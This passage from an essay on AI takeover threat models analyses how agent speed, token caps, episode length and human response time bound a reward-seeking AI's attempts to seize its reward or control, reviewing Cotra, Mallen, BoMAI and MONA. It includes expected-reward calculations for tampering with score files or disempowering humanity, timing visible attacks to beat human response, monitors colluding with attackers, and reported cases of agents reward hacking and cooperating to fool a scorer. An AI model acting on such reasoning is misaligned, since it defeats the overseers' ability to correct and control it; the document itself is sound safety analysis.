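Speed doesn't change a cap on the number of actions, since an agent allowed 1,000 actions gets 1,000 whether they take ten seconds or a week. Testers often instead cap tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task rises with the time a skilled person would need, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. When the cap on AISI's cybersecurity tasks was raised from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, the length of task that the best models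 could complete 80% of the time rose from roughly two hours to 14.

AISI wants testers to raise their caps so that they don't underestimate what models can do. Its results also suggest that a low cap prevents long attacks, however fast the model runs. But a low cap rules out long useful tasks too, and it will protect less over time because newer models solve some tasks with fewer tokens. The cap has to apply to all copies of the agent combined, since 64 copies with 1,000 actions each can take 64,000 actions in total.

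If an event ends the horizon, the effect of speed depends on what triggers the event. Grading at 5 pm is a clock deadline. In the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, an agent's run ended when it submitted its work, so the agent could decide, within its budget, when its horizon ended. Even a slow agent can then try to seize control before submitting. If a person doesn't grade the work until two days later, and the agent keeps running in the meantime, an agent with s = 50 gets another 2,400 hours of human-equivalent work.

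### Thinking time and waiting time

An attempt to seize control consists partly of work that a faster system finishes sooner, such as planning and writing code, and partly of waiting. If the work would take a person C hours and the waiting takes P hours, the seizure time is

τ = C/s + P.

P is the time taken up by physical processes, network delays and waiting for other people to respond. Suppose the thinking, C, takes 2,000 hours at human speed, about one working year, and P is 72 hours. The whole attempt then takes 2,072 hours at human speed. If the AI thinks 50 times as fast (s = 50), the thinking takes 40 hours and the attempt takes 112. At s = 1,000, the thinking takes two hours and the attempt takes 74. Going from s = 50 to s = 1,000 makes the thinking 20 times as fast but shortens the attempt by only about a third, because P is still 72 hours.

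The next table keeps C at 2,000 hours and varies the waiting time. The illustrative values are one hour for a seizure that involves only files and servers, 72 hours for one that needs a few people to respond, and six months for one that needs new equipment.

| Speed ratio | P = 1 hour | P = 72 hours | P = 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,001 hours | 2,072 hours | 6,380 hours |
| 50 | 41 hours | 112 hours | 4,420 hours |
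| 1,000 | 3 hours | 74 hours | 4,382 hours |

A thousandfold increase in speed makes the digital seizure 667 times as fast and the physical one less than 1.5 times as fast. Carlsmith's assumption that seizing control takes at least six months is therefore much more likely to hold for a takeover that depends on factories or troops than for seizing a reward channel, which may need little besides access to the right computer.

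An attempt fits within a horizon of H hours only if H is greater than P and s is greater than C/(H − P). With an eight-hour horizon, the digital seizure fits once s passes about 286, while the 72-hour one doesn't fit at any speed. This calculation counts the time the agent needs to use its control as part of P.

The formula assumes that the agent thinks and waits one after the other. If it can do both at once, the 112-hour attempt takes only 72 hours. But many attempts alternate between taking a small action and waiting for its result. An agent that has to send 2,000 commands, and wait two minutes for each reply before sending the next, will wait 67 hours however fast it thinks.

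A fast system can also save time by choosing a plan that requires more thinking but less waiting. Suppose a second plan takes 4,000 hours of work but only 24 hours of waiting. A person would reject it because it takes 4,024 hours, compared with 2,072 for the first plan. At s = 50, the second plan is slightly faster (104 hours instead of 112), and at s = 1,000 it is much faster (28 instead of 74). So an estimate of P based on how people would seize control may be too high for a fast system, which would choose a different plan.

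### A falling teacup and a station platform

Nick Bostrom considered far higher speeds in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defines a speed superintelligence as a system that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster (definition given in Pablo's Effective Altruism Forum entry, *Speed superintelligence*). His simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a working computer copy of a human brain, running on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, the emulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day (passage reproduced in Milan, 2024, *On the potential of superfast minds*).

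Bostrom then imagines a mind running at 10,000 times human speed while a friend drops a teacup. In his account, the cup seems to fall for several hours, long enough for the mind to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. (A one-meter fall takes just under half a second, which would feel like about 75 minutes.) But delivery is no faster, so if the replacement arrives the next day, the mind has experienced a 27-year wait.

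The AI researcher Andrew Critch makes a similar comparison in *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps*. He found that people who heard one story of an AI disaster would think of a way to avoid it and stop worrying. So he began showing them a slow-motion video in which people near an arriving train hardly move, and asking them to imagine AI systems all over the world deciding and acting 10 million times faster than people for a year. To such systems, humans would be nearly stationary, like plants or rocks. Critch thinks this makes it easier to see how a digital civilization could end up leaving no humans alive.

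A commenter says the figure of 10 million comes from dividing a computer chip's billion cycles a second by the roughly 100 times a second that a brain cell can fire. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, supposes that matching one neural operation takes a thousand transistor operations, which would still leave a ratio of 10,000. Neither number measures s, because a large language model performs billions of operations for each word it produces.

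Most objections to Critch's comparison concern P. One commenter points out that moving a drone 100 times as fast takes at least 10,000 times the energy, because energy rises with the square of velocity. Another mentions the speed of light. Even at that speed, a signal needs about 0.07 seconds to reach the other side of the world, which would feel like more than a week to a mind running 10 million times as fast as ours. An AI that needs people to do things for it would also have to wait for them.

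One reply compares the situation to a war in which one side gets only four days for every year the other side gets, a speed ratio of about 100. The slower side would be at a terrible disadvantage even if it could plan in perfect secrecy. The comparison is convincing about planning, but the faster side would still have to wait for its equipment. The reply also suggests that AI systems may have to wait for people less often, because people who let AI make more of their decisions will be able to act faster than those who don't.

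The comparison may also work with less extreme numbers. A commenter calculates from the frame rates that the video slows events by a factor of only about 26, and the people in it look almost still.

### How long people take to respond

An agent has to finish before its horizon ends and before people stop it. Human response time runs from the first noticeable sign of an attempt until people stop it. It limits only the visible part of the attempt, since people can't respond to preparation they can't see.

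Suppose that 1,900 of the 2,000 hours of work are hidden planning, and that the visible part is the other 100 hours plus half an hour of waiting. An agent at s = 50 finishes the visible part in two and a half hours, and one at s = 1,000 finishes it in 36 minutes. If people need an hour to respond, they can stop the slower agent but not the faster one. At s = 200 the visible part lasts exactly an hour, so they would be too late at any higher speed. OpenAI's target since the July attack, which allows up to an hour between an alarming signal and a pause, would be fast enough for the slower agent if the signal came as soon as the visible part began. The eight days it took in July would have been too slow for either agent.

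Shortening the agent's horizon leaves people's response time unchanged and can even make their response irrelevant. An agent whose grade arrives in ten minutes benefits before people can complete an hour-long response. A fast agent can also delay the visible part until just before grading. At s = 1,000, the agent in the example could start 36 minutes before the grade is recorded, so people who take an hour to respond would always be too late.

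Software that pauses an agent automatically can respond in seconds, but developers have to trust it to interrupt legitimate work without human approval. If a person has to confirm each alarm, the response can be no faster than that person.

### Faster thought and more copies

A developer can get more work done per hour by running a model faster or by running more copies of it. The two are equivalent only if the work can be divided neatly among the copies. *Superintelligence 5*, a commentary on Bostrom's book, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person at ten times normal speed would find it ten times as fast, while ten people searching at once would be only a bit faster than one.

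Suppose that a tenth of the 2,000 hours of work has to be done in order because each step depends on the one before. A single system with s = 50 finishes all the work in 40 hours. Fifty copies at human speed need 236 hours, 200 for the ordered part and 36 for the rest, and adding more copies can't bring the total below 200. Under a tight deadline, parallel copies are therefore less useful than their total output suggests.

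Copies have other advantages. A commenter on Critch's post notes that an AI could talk to thousands of people at once and give each its full attention, so it would spend less time waiting for any one of them. Copies can also try the same task separately. If each has a 2% chance of finding a way into a system, and the chances are independent, there is a 73% chance that at least one of 64 copies succeeds. However, people may be more likely to notice if there are more attempts.

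### Measured speeds in 2026

In May 2026, the programmer Jarred Sumner used a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from another programming language into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the original had about 535,000 lines of code and that the translation took 11 days, with about 64 copies of the model running at the peak. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

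At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 6,000 hours of human work in 264 hours of clock time, so s was about 23 for the whole project. Divided among 64 copies, that is about 0.36 per copy, which is slower than a person. The project was fast because many copies ran around the clock. Fewer than 64 copies ran for some of the time, so the true figure per copy is probably higher.

The models wrote 690 million tokens over the 11 days, an average of about 730 a second, or 11 a second for each of 64 copies. The project's log shows about 758,000 lines of code added in the first nine hours, but none of the initial code worked, and the rest of the 11 days went mostly to fixing it. Each copy must have written faster than its average when it wasn't waiting, and there was a lot of waiting because one slow file search could freeze the disk for minutes, some tests took more than a minute each, and the machine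 crashed several times. If waiting took up half the 264 hours, the copies together worked at about s = 45 during the other half.

Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, and the human estimate is his own. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 of the new code files in his installed copy of Anthropic's coding tool. This confirms that the company is using the result, but not that people would have taken as long as Sumner estimated. The task also suited parallel copies unusually well, because they had a working program to translate, 1,448 files to divide among themselves and a test suite with about a million checks. An agent trying to seize control would rarely have such a reliable way to check its progress. Sumner also watched the process and corrected it when it went wrong.

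AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network resembles a seizure more closely. The attack has 32 steps, from initial exploration of the network to full takeover, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May 2026 a newer version of that model had finished in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

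These results show that models can do 20 hours' worth of this work, but not how fast they do it. AISI reports the models' progress by the number of tokens they used, up to 100 million, and no model finished with fewer than 30 million. The speed ratio would be 10 if a run lasted two hours and 0.5 if it lasted 40. METR (2026) points out that comparing the effort of people and agents requires a common unit, such as dollars. Tokens are hard to convert into hours because the count includes both what the models read and what they write. In Sumner's project, more than 99% of the tokens were text that the models read.

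If a model ran at s = 20 and hardly had to wait, it could complete the simulated attack within the hour OpenAI allows itself to respond. But AISI gave the models access to the network at the start, the network had no active defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore says it can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. The simulation leaves out most of the waiting and all of the human response. Neither it nor the Bun project required anyone to build equipment or win over reluctant people, and P is likely to be largest for those tasks.

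## Whether one episode's reward could motivate a takeover

A takeover that depends on factories or troops would take months, however fast AI systems think. An agent that only wants a good grade on its current task would need a strong reason to attempt anything so slow. Cotra argues that a sufficiently capable agent would have such a reason.

### From full marks to a takeover

Cotra supposes that Alex, the model in her story about the company Magma, learns in training to make creative plans for getting reward, and that its many copies go on doing so after deployment. She then reasons as follows:

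1. People won't always give Alex the maximum reward. They make mistakes, and they also have to hold something back, because training improves a model only if better work earns more than worse work.
2. If Alex had secure control of its rewards, it could set them all to the maximum.
3. As the copies become more capable relative to people, they become more likely to win that control. At some point, an attempt has a higher expected reward than continuing to do what people want.

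In Cotra's account, Alex takes over because training successfully taught it the skill it was rewarded for, and it applies that skill to a new situation. Cotra therefore expects the problem to get worse as models get better at generalizing.

She thinks a takeover is more likely than not if companies race to build the most powerful models they can, training on human feedback keeps working at that scale, and the companies take only basic precautions. She finds it plausible that training on human feedback will keep working, but she adopts the other two assumptions to make the discussion clearer, not because she believes them.

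With a single final grade, a takeover attempt has a higher expected reward than cooperating when its probability of success, p, exceeds the expected grade for cooperating, g. Cotra argues in her first step that g stays below 1, and in her third that p rises with capability. But p might level off before it reaches g. If people give Alex 99% of the maximum grade for cooperating, a takeover attempt needs more than a 99% chance of success to have the higher expected reward. A more capable Alex may also earn better grades by cooperating, which would raise g.

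The second step appeals most to an agent that counts all its future rewards. In Cotra's scenario, Alex forces its rewards to stay high indefinitely, which would be worth little to an on-episode reward seeker. Cotra also compares a takeover only with cooperation, and doesn't consider whether Alex could get full reward by seizing something smaller.

### A coup too quick to correct

If Alex tries to take over too early and Magma stops it, Cotra expects Magma to penalize the attempt and any similar conduct in Alex's past, and to train Alex on artificial situations that tempt it to misbehave again. She thinks this would greatly reduce the misconduct Magma can detect, but would mainly teach Alex to avoid anything people could later punish.

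Alex would escape punishment if it carried out what Cotra calls a "swift and decisive coup," taking away the engineers' power to change its rewards before they understood its plan.

Only the visible part of the coup has to be swift, so Alex could prepare for months if the preparation looked like ordinary work. But an on-episode reward seeker with a week-long episode would have to fit both the preparation and the coup into that week. A coup could therefore be quick enough to surprise people but, with preparation included, take too long to motivate the agent.

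### How much happens within one episode

Alex Mallen discusses this problem in two 2026 essays for Redwood Research. He calls models that pursue success in training "fitness-seekers." They include on-episode reward seekers, models that want each individual action reinforced, and models that want to be the ones a company deploys.

In Redwood Research's first essay, Mallen considers how long an on-episode reward seeker thinks its episode is when it has access that would make it dangerous. Suppose an AI builds one training environment for other models and receives its reward when it finishes. Mallen thinks it is unlikely to be able to disempower humanity irreversibly before then. If it instead thinks of its whole deployment as one episode, a takeover becomes a much more plausible way to get a high reward. In his six-month example in *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith assumes episodes too short for a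 takeover to earn that reward.

One conversation can contain several episodes. If a model finishes a task and then receives a separate reward for checking its own work, the check is a new episode. Work from many conversations can also belong to one episode if a company grades it together.

Redwood Research suggests that a model might treat its whole deployment as one very long episode if the company keeps training it on its real work and rewards each action by how much it seems to contribute to the deployment's success. The size of the assignment also matters, because a model told to advance the frontier of AI has more room to seize control on a large scale than one told to improve one part of training with a small share of the budget.

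In many deployments, nobody trains the model on what it does, so there is no reward to seek. Mallen thinks a reward seeker's behavior would then be ambiguous. It might imagine the most likely way its situation could be a training episode, and act as though it were in that episode. A model trained on eight-hour tasks might see a six-month deployment as a series of short episodes or as one episode of unfamiliar length.

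Some models might seek reward over less than an episode. A "return-on-the-action seeker" pursues only the discounted sum of the rewards that follow its current action. Mallen considers it nearly impossible to take over with one action, so such a model would need its later actions to support the takeover. But if the only reward comes at the end of the episode, every action has the same return. The model then behaves like an on-episode reward seeker, and developers couldn't tell from its ordinary work which kind they had.

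### Copies with separate rewards

Cotra describes the copies of Alex as a civilization that acts together to seize its rewards. If each copy cares only about the reward for its own task, the copies have no common goal, and Mallen thinks one would report another for a reward.

This makes such models useful as monitors. Suppose a company has one copy watch another for misconduct. The monitor gains nothing from the other copy's success, and it may get a bad grade if it hides an attack that people later discover. Mallen suggests that Cotra's story might have gone differently if Magma had used monitors like this.

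A monitor of this kind reports what it expects people to reward. If an attack is so subtle that developers wouldn't recognize it even after careful inspection, the monitor may expect no reward for pointing it out. The attacker might also trick the monitor, or promise it a high reward after the attack succeeds.

The promise raises a problem known as Parfit's hitchhiker. A man stranded in the desert promises to pay a driver for a ride once they reach town. After they arrive, the man has no selfish reason to pay, so a driver who foresees this leaves him in the desert. Similarly, copies that have won control of the reward system have no selfish reason to keep their promise to the monitor that let them through.

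Suppose the monitor expects a grade of 0.8 for reporting the attack. If it stays silent, it gets 1 if the attack succeeds and the winners keep their word, and 0 otherwise. If the attack has a 90% chance of success, silence is better only if the monitor is at least 89% sure that the winners will keep their word. The monitor also has to care about a reward that arrives after the attack. Mallen suggests that companies could delete the records of a monitor's work so that nobody could reward it later.

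He still doesn't find these obstacles very reassuring. Once the winners control the reward system, they can reward their helpers while giving up almost nothing, so a little goodwill or a habit of keeping easy bargains would be enough to make them do it. Free riding is harder to solve. If every copy will get full reward after a takeover whether or not it helped, each would rather let others risk getting caught. Mallen works through these problems for separate actions within one episode, but they apply equally to separate copies.

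The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had separate tasks but cooperated anyway. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*, an interview about the investigation, reports that one agent with a solvable task solved it properly, then confirmed for the others that their calculated flag matched the real one. Another, asked to risk its own task, reasoned, "We should obey collective." So copies with separate scores don't always act selfishly. But these agents may not have been reward seekers, and nobody had offered them a reward for reporting one another, so the incident is not a good test of how a monitor rewarded for reporting other copies would behave.

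Copies of a model could also share a goal if each one regards all the copies as itself. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* (2026) points out that training text usually refers to an AI by its model name, as if all its copies were one individual. Developers may reinforce this by training a consistent character. A model might then want high reward for every copy that shares its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior. The essay offers one piece of evidence, which it calls weak. When researchers asked a model that had learned to reward hack to write instructions for a program that detects reward hacking, the model considered how to weaken the program subtly, although the program would not be used on its current episode.

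Assuming that a near-future model seeks reward at all, the essay tentatively assigns a 55% chance to on-episode reward seeking and 45% to wider reward seeking. These estimates are based on intuition, but they imply that copies of a reward-seeking model are only slightly more likely than not to have separate goals.

### Taking what people would have given

Even a group of copies that could take over might not need to, because a company could satisfy many reward seekers by recording a perfect score, which costs almost nothing. Mallen shares some of the skepticism that such a modest goal would directly motivate taking over the world.

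His answer is what he calls outcome enforcement. An agent may seize and guard a prize that people could easily grant, because doing so is more reliable than trusting them to grant it. People can change their minds, and those who promised the prize can lose power, particularly if advanced AI is upsetting the balance of power. If an agent expects people to grant full reward 98% of the time and a takeover to succeed 99% of the time, the takeover raises its chance of full reward by one percentage point. An agent that cares only about expected reward would take over for that gain, though most people wouldn't start a war for it.

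Mallen also thinks earlier models could make a takeover easier. Models that want good grades have reason to produce work that looks good when people check it, whether or not it is good. If they do this for long enough, the developers may no longer know what is happening in their own project. A later model might then take control by quietly steering the project while everything appeared to be going well. This would take much less time than a takeover that depends on building weapons or robots.

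Weaker models might instead start unauthorized copies of themselves on the company's computers, where they could explore without monitoring. Mallen worries that large amounts of unsupervised thinking would lead such copies toward more ambitious goals. But if the model is a reward seeker, a copy that believes nobody is watching will probably also conclude that nobody will train it, so it has no reward to gain and no obvious reason to help the model that launched it.

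Mallen considers the risk high if models are still fitness-seekers when they could easily take over. He is unsure they will be, because competition and reflection may favor more ambitious goals, and developers may by then have better ways to shape a model's motives directly. He calls his analysis speculative, and no experiment has tested outcome enforcement at this scale.

### Three sizes of seizure

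Outcome enforcement explains why an agent might want to control its reward, but not why it would need to control anything else. The *Appendices* to Cotra's essay list much smaller ways Alex might seize control during training. It could edit the record of its actions before people review it, change the rating website so that a "thumbs down" is stored as a "thumbs up," or bribe an employee. Cotra is unsure how often Alex would try, because such opportunities might be rare and people might later discover the tampering and penalize it.

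Suppose an agent can either work honestly or attempt one of several seizures of different sizes. Honest work has an expected grade of 0.9, a successful seizure gets the maximum grade of 1, and a failed one gets 0. The agent has a year to act, keeps running after it submits its work, and cares about the grade that stands once people can no longer correct it.

| Seizure | Time needed | Chance of gaining control | Grade survives an hour of review | Grade survives a day of review | Grade survives a year of review |
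|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alter a score file | 5 minutes | 98% | 99% | 40% | 5% |
| Hold a data center for a day | 3 days | 70% | 100% | 98% | 5% |
| Disempower humanity | 200 days | 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If people have only an hour to correct the grade, altering the file gives the agent a 97% chance of full marks. Holding the data center would make the altered grade one percentage point more likely to survive, but the agent would be 28 points less likely to gain control in the first place. If people have a day or a year to correct it, honest work is better than any of the three seizures.

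Suppose a much more capable agent has a 99% chance of altering the file, a 97% chance of holding the data center and a 93% chance of disempowering humanity. The next table gives its expected grades.

| Plan | An hour of review | A day of review | A year of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Alter a score file | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Hold a data center for a day | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
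| Disempower humanity | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

With an hour of review, this agent would still alter the file rather than try to defeat humanity, even though it would probably succeed. A larger seizure is better only if it is more likely to succeed than the smaller one is to work and go uncorrected, so here the agent would have to be more than 98% sure of defeating humanity. The smallest seizure that secures the grade will therefore usually be best, because a larger one means overcoming more people and adds little to a grade that is already nearly certain.

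The time each seizure takes further limits the agent's options. In eight hours, it could only alter the file. In a week, it could also hold the data center, but disempowering humanity would take at least 200 days.

### What makes a larger seizure worthwhile

In the example, the more capable agent turns to larger seizures when people have longer to correct the grade. Cotra describes this situation, where later penalties remove the gain from small acts of tampering and leave the coup as the best plan. The same year of review makes the less capable agent do honest work. Late correction therefore protects people as long as models are unlikely to win a large conflict.

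Penalties for failure can help deter even the more capable agent. If a failed takeover is graded −1 instead of 0, the expected grade from attempting one falls from 0.93 to 0.86, which is lower than the grade for honest work. But this works only if people can still enter the penalty after the attempt fails.

Developers can also set traps. Cotra's *Appendices* consider giving a model apparent chances to hack the rating website during training and penalizing it if it takes them. Suppose the more capable agent thinks there is a one-in-five chance that an unprotected score file is a trap. With an hour of review, its expected grade from altering the file drops from 0.98 to 0.78, which is lower than its expected grade from honest work.

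Developers would find it much harder to stage a convincing opportunity to defeat humanity than one for a small seizure of control. Cotra notes that a model could wait for evidence too expensive to fake, and credits the researcher Paul Christiano with the example of someone factoring an extremely large number. Developers wouldn't pay for such a calculation just to make a training exercise look real. Traps are therefore likely to discourage small seizures more than a takeover.

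An agent can also attempt something larger than it first intended. Suppose it alters a file at 10 am, an engineer starts examining the file at noon, and the agent's grade becomes final at 5 pm. Like an agent whose honest work has failed, it now has little to lose by trying to lock the engineer out. Redwood Research describes a similar process in which a model that has hidden one problem has a growing incentive to hide the cover-up too.

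The number of rewards at stake matters too. Suppose a deployment lasts a year and the more capable agent receives a daily grade of up to 1. Honest work earns 0.9 a day, or about 329 over the year. If the agent alters the score file each day, with a 1% daily chance of getting caught and shut down, it can expect only about 96. If it works honestly for 200 days while preparing a takeover that has a 93% chance of success and would give it full marks for the remaining 165 days, it can expect about 333. So an agent that treats the whole year as one episode does best by taking over, while one that cares only about today's grade does best by altering today's file.

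## Keeping the horizon short, and how it lengthens

If episode length can determine whether an agent alters a file or attempts a takeover, developers have good reason to keep episodes short. They also have to keep the rest of training and deployment from lengthening them again.

### A sealed room

Cohen's sealed room comes from *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019), which gives a detailed theoretical design for an agent called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI. The agent cares only about reward it receives before its human operator leaves the room.

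At each step, BoMAI displays text on a screen, and the operator enters a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent maximizes the sum of these rewards over the current episode, which has a fixed maximum number of steps. When the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent gets a reward of 0 for each remaining step. The agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can't leave until all the episode's rewards are set. Control of a government would therefore come too late to increase its reward for the episode, even if the agent knew how to get it.

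BoMAI learns from all its past episodes. In some of them a second person, the mentor, chooses its actions, and this happens less often as the agent has less to learn. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, if its initial hypotheses include the true ones about the world and the mentor. To be sure of including them, BoMAI would have to consider an enormous number of programs, some of which simulate the whole world, so nobody could run such an agent.

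The room works only if the agent also believes that outside events can't affect its reward. The computer stores each reward in memory, and the agent might wonder whether it could trick the operator into doing something after leaving the room that changes the stored number. As with the camera pointed at Cohen's magic box, two explanations fit the agent's experience. Its reward may be the number the operator enters or the number in memory, and these differ only if someone tampers with the memory.

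Cohen and colleagues respond by making the agent favor explanations that need little memory to work out what happens during an episode. They multiply an explanation's starting weight by β, a number between 0 and 1, for each memory cell it uses. If β is 0.5, an explanation that uses ten more cells than another starts with about a thousandth of the weight. An explanation in which outside events affect the current reward has to track those events as well as the room, so it should need more cells. The safety proof assumes that every sufficiently accurate explanation of this dangerous kind needs more memory than the true explanation. If that assumption holds and β is small enough, the agent will almost certainly settle on harmless explanations eventually.

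The evidence for this assumption is thin. Across ten standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole or landing a simulated spacecraft, the smallest successful neural network on a public leaderboard was generally larger for larger environments. The paper presents this only as a sign that researchers could test the assumption. A better test would compare a model of one environment with a model of the same environment plus its surroundings.

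The proof also covers only what happens eventually. The argument about the period before that is informal. The agent should learn early on that its rewards stop when the door opens, long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) restates the result but still makes only informal claims about this period.

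### What a leak would change

In the proposed design, the operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete ones, with a near-vacuum in each gap and a metal cage to block radio signals. The operator types by interrupting laser beams and can't reach the computer. If the pressure rises in either gap during an episode, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole installation. Cohen and colleagues think a large company could afford to build this, and that the operator's job would be much safer than a coal miner's.

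The paper's argument implies that power outside the room becomes useful again if the room leaks, though the paper doesn't work through this case. Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps and the agent finds a hidden network connection. By step 10 it has hired someone outside, and by step 60 that person has found a way to force the operator to enter a 1 every time. The agent then collects full reward for the last 40 steps. Penalizing memory no longer helps, because it relies on the dangerous explanation needing more memory than the true one, and with a leak they are the same explanation.

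A connection that only let information out would also be a problem. The paper considers whether BoMAI might blackmail the operator by threatening to cause damage outside. It treats this as a minor concern because the agent could carry out the threat only through the operator, who could prevent the damage by doing nothing after leaving. If the agent could send messages out by itself, the threat would be much more credible, and the operator could give in and grant the reward before the episode ended.

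Even in a perfectly sealed room, the agent has a reason to give answers that are convincing rather than correct. Cohen and colleagues accept this because people can discover a bad answer later and return better prepared. The bigger practical problem is that many useful agents can't work in a sealed room. For example, an agent that maintains a company's servers has to change things outside the room before anyone can grade its work.

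### Approving one step at a time

*MONA*, the Google DeepMind paper with the box-pushing agent, proposes a method for agents that do act in the world. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Where ordinary reinforcement learning looks at the sum of all rewards, MONA adjusts an agent toward the action a that, in situation s, maximizes

I(s, a) + A(s, a),

where I is the immediate reward and A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. In practice, developers record the agent's run, cut it into single steps, add the overseer's approval to the reward for each, and train on every step as if it were a complete episode. The agent can still carry out long projects, because the overseer approves of steps that advance them. But training no longer favors a plan just because it turned out to pay.

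Suppose an agent first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The overseer checks whether the tests are correct but may not notice that they are too easy. These rewards are invented for illustration:

| Plan | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests, honest program | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Easy tests, program that passes only those | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

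Ordinary training favors the easy tests because they lead to a higher total reward. When the agent writes the tests, MONA compares only the 0.8 for thorough tests with the 0.7 for easy ones, so it favors thorough tests. This works even if the overseer doesn't recognize the trick.

When the agent writes the program, however, it can make the program recognize each test input and print the expected answer. That earns 1.0 immediately, compared with 0.6 for honest work, so MONA favors it too. The researchers acknowledge this weakness. Similarly, if an agent can overwrite its score with one command and the overseer doesn't notice, the altered score is the immediate reward, and MONA does nothing to discourage the command.

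They also prove a general version of the result. When a MONA agent chooses an action, it has an incentive to control the current state, its immediate reward and the approval for that action, but not any later state or reward. So it may still try to fool the overseer about its current action, but it has no incentive to weaken the overseer for the sake of a later one.

### Three tests of MONA

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, giving both methods the same rewards in each comparison. The first two environments used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and had two steps per episode.

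| Task | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write ten tests, then a program (649 problems for training, 500 for evaluation) | Wrote trivial tests and wrong programs that passed them | Lower measured reward, but better results on hidden tests |
| Summarize a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Concealed the nationality in the summary and used it | About the best score possible without the nationality |
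| Push one box into a hole on a small grid | Blocked the camera and pushed in two | Pushed in one |

In the programming task, the ordinary agent was clearly cheating after about 500 training steps. When asked to sort a list of numbers, it wrote a program that returned the list unchanged and repeated the same test ten times, using an already sorted list.

The loan data was designed to reward discrimination. The applicant's nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while their cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned −1, so an agent that used only cash flow could average 0.4. The ordinary agent scored higher, although a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found almost none. The agent had learned to describe the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English than when the applicant was Welsh.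 When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's score hardly changed.

On the grid, looking further ahead created a risk that the agent would block the camera, but it also helped the agent complete the task when the overseer's estimates were poor. With MONA, an agent that started out always blocking the camera learned to stop.

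These are small, artificial tests, built so that ordinary training would go wrong in a known way. In the programming task, the researchers told the model that it was a bad programmer, because otherwise it had little left to learn. In a fourth environment, where two agents bid against each other in auctions, ordinary training never produced the stable collusion the researchers expected, so they couldn't tell whether MONA would prevent it.

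### How MONA's protection can fail

MONA depends on the overseer judging an action before seeing its results. In one variation of the loan task, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model make the decision, then approved or rejected the summary based on the result. The agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone swayed that copy, and nationality affected the decisions again. Basing approval on results had restored the incentive that MONA is meant to remove.

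The length of a step also matters. A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response that it could react to, so a single step might be a script that finds the score file, changes it and deletes the log. More capable models can fit more into one script. *MONA* recommends keeping steps well below the length at which they could do unacceptable damage, but developers may find that length hard to judge for a system much more capable than they are.

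MONA also keeps the agent from learning good plans that its overseer can't understand. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo made a move that experts first thought was a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. The researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, which they considered too weak to justify this loss. That advice seems less sound after July 2026, when agents spent days preparing to fool a scorer, the kind of multistep plan MONA is meant to discourage.

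Redwood Research suggests using MONA to produce return-on-the-action seekers, which care only about the rewards that follow their current action. Developers would train the model with separate approval for each action, then set the approval to zero in deployment so that the model would work toward the final grade as hard as an on-episode reward seeker does. But the model would then also have a reason to prepare multistep hacks again. The only remaining protection would be the same obstacles to collusion that separate copies face, and it is doubtful that those would hold. Redwood Research adds that MONA might instead produce a jumble of other motives.

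### Whether the reach of reward limits the reach of goals

In 2025, two AI safety researchers debated whether this kind of time limit matters. One had argued that training on visible behavior teaches a model to avoid getting caught rather than to behave well, and that the model would develop the goal of getting a copy of itself loose on the internet to gather money and power. The other replied that any reward depends on what the model did over some limited period, T. He expected a model to seek power only if doing so would increase its reward within T, which is currently short. He thought this was true of ordinary reinforcement learning as well as MONA.

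The first researcher answered that T needn't limit how far ahead a model plans. He was thinking mainly of a future system that, like a person, could imagine the results of a plan years away and find them attractive. He gave the example of his ten-year-old son, who was pursuing a 30-year career plan. But he conceded that this was a secondary objection to MONA, which he rejected mainly because he thought it would make systems less capable. His critic thought the objection supported the conclusion that "this might happen," not that such training was doomed.

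The critic is right about an on-episode reward seeker, but the boy's career plan shows that a mind can come to want other things. Neither researcher had evidence about how often training produces goals that extend past T.

### Longer episodes

Developers can lengthen the horizon by training on longer tasks. Carlsmith considers a model whose training accounts for the consequences of its actions over a full month. If that model sought reward on the episode, it would have reason to support any seizure of the reward process that increased its reward within the month.

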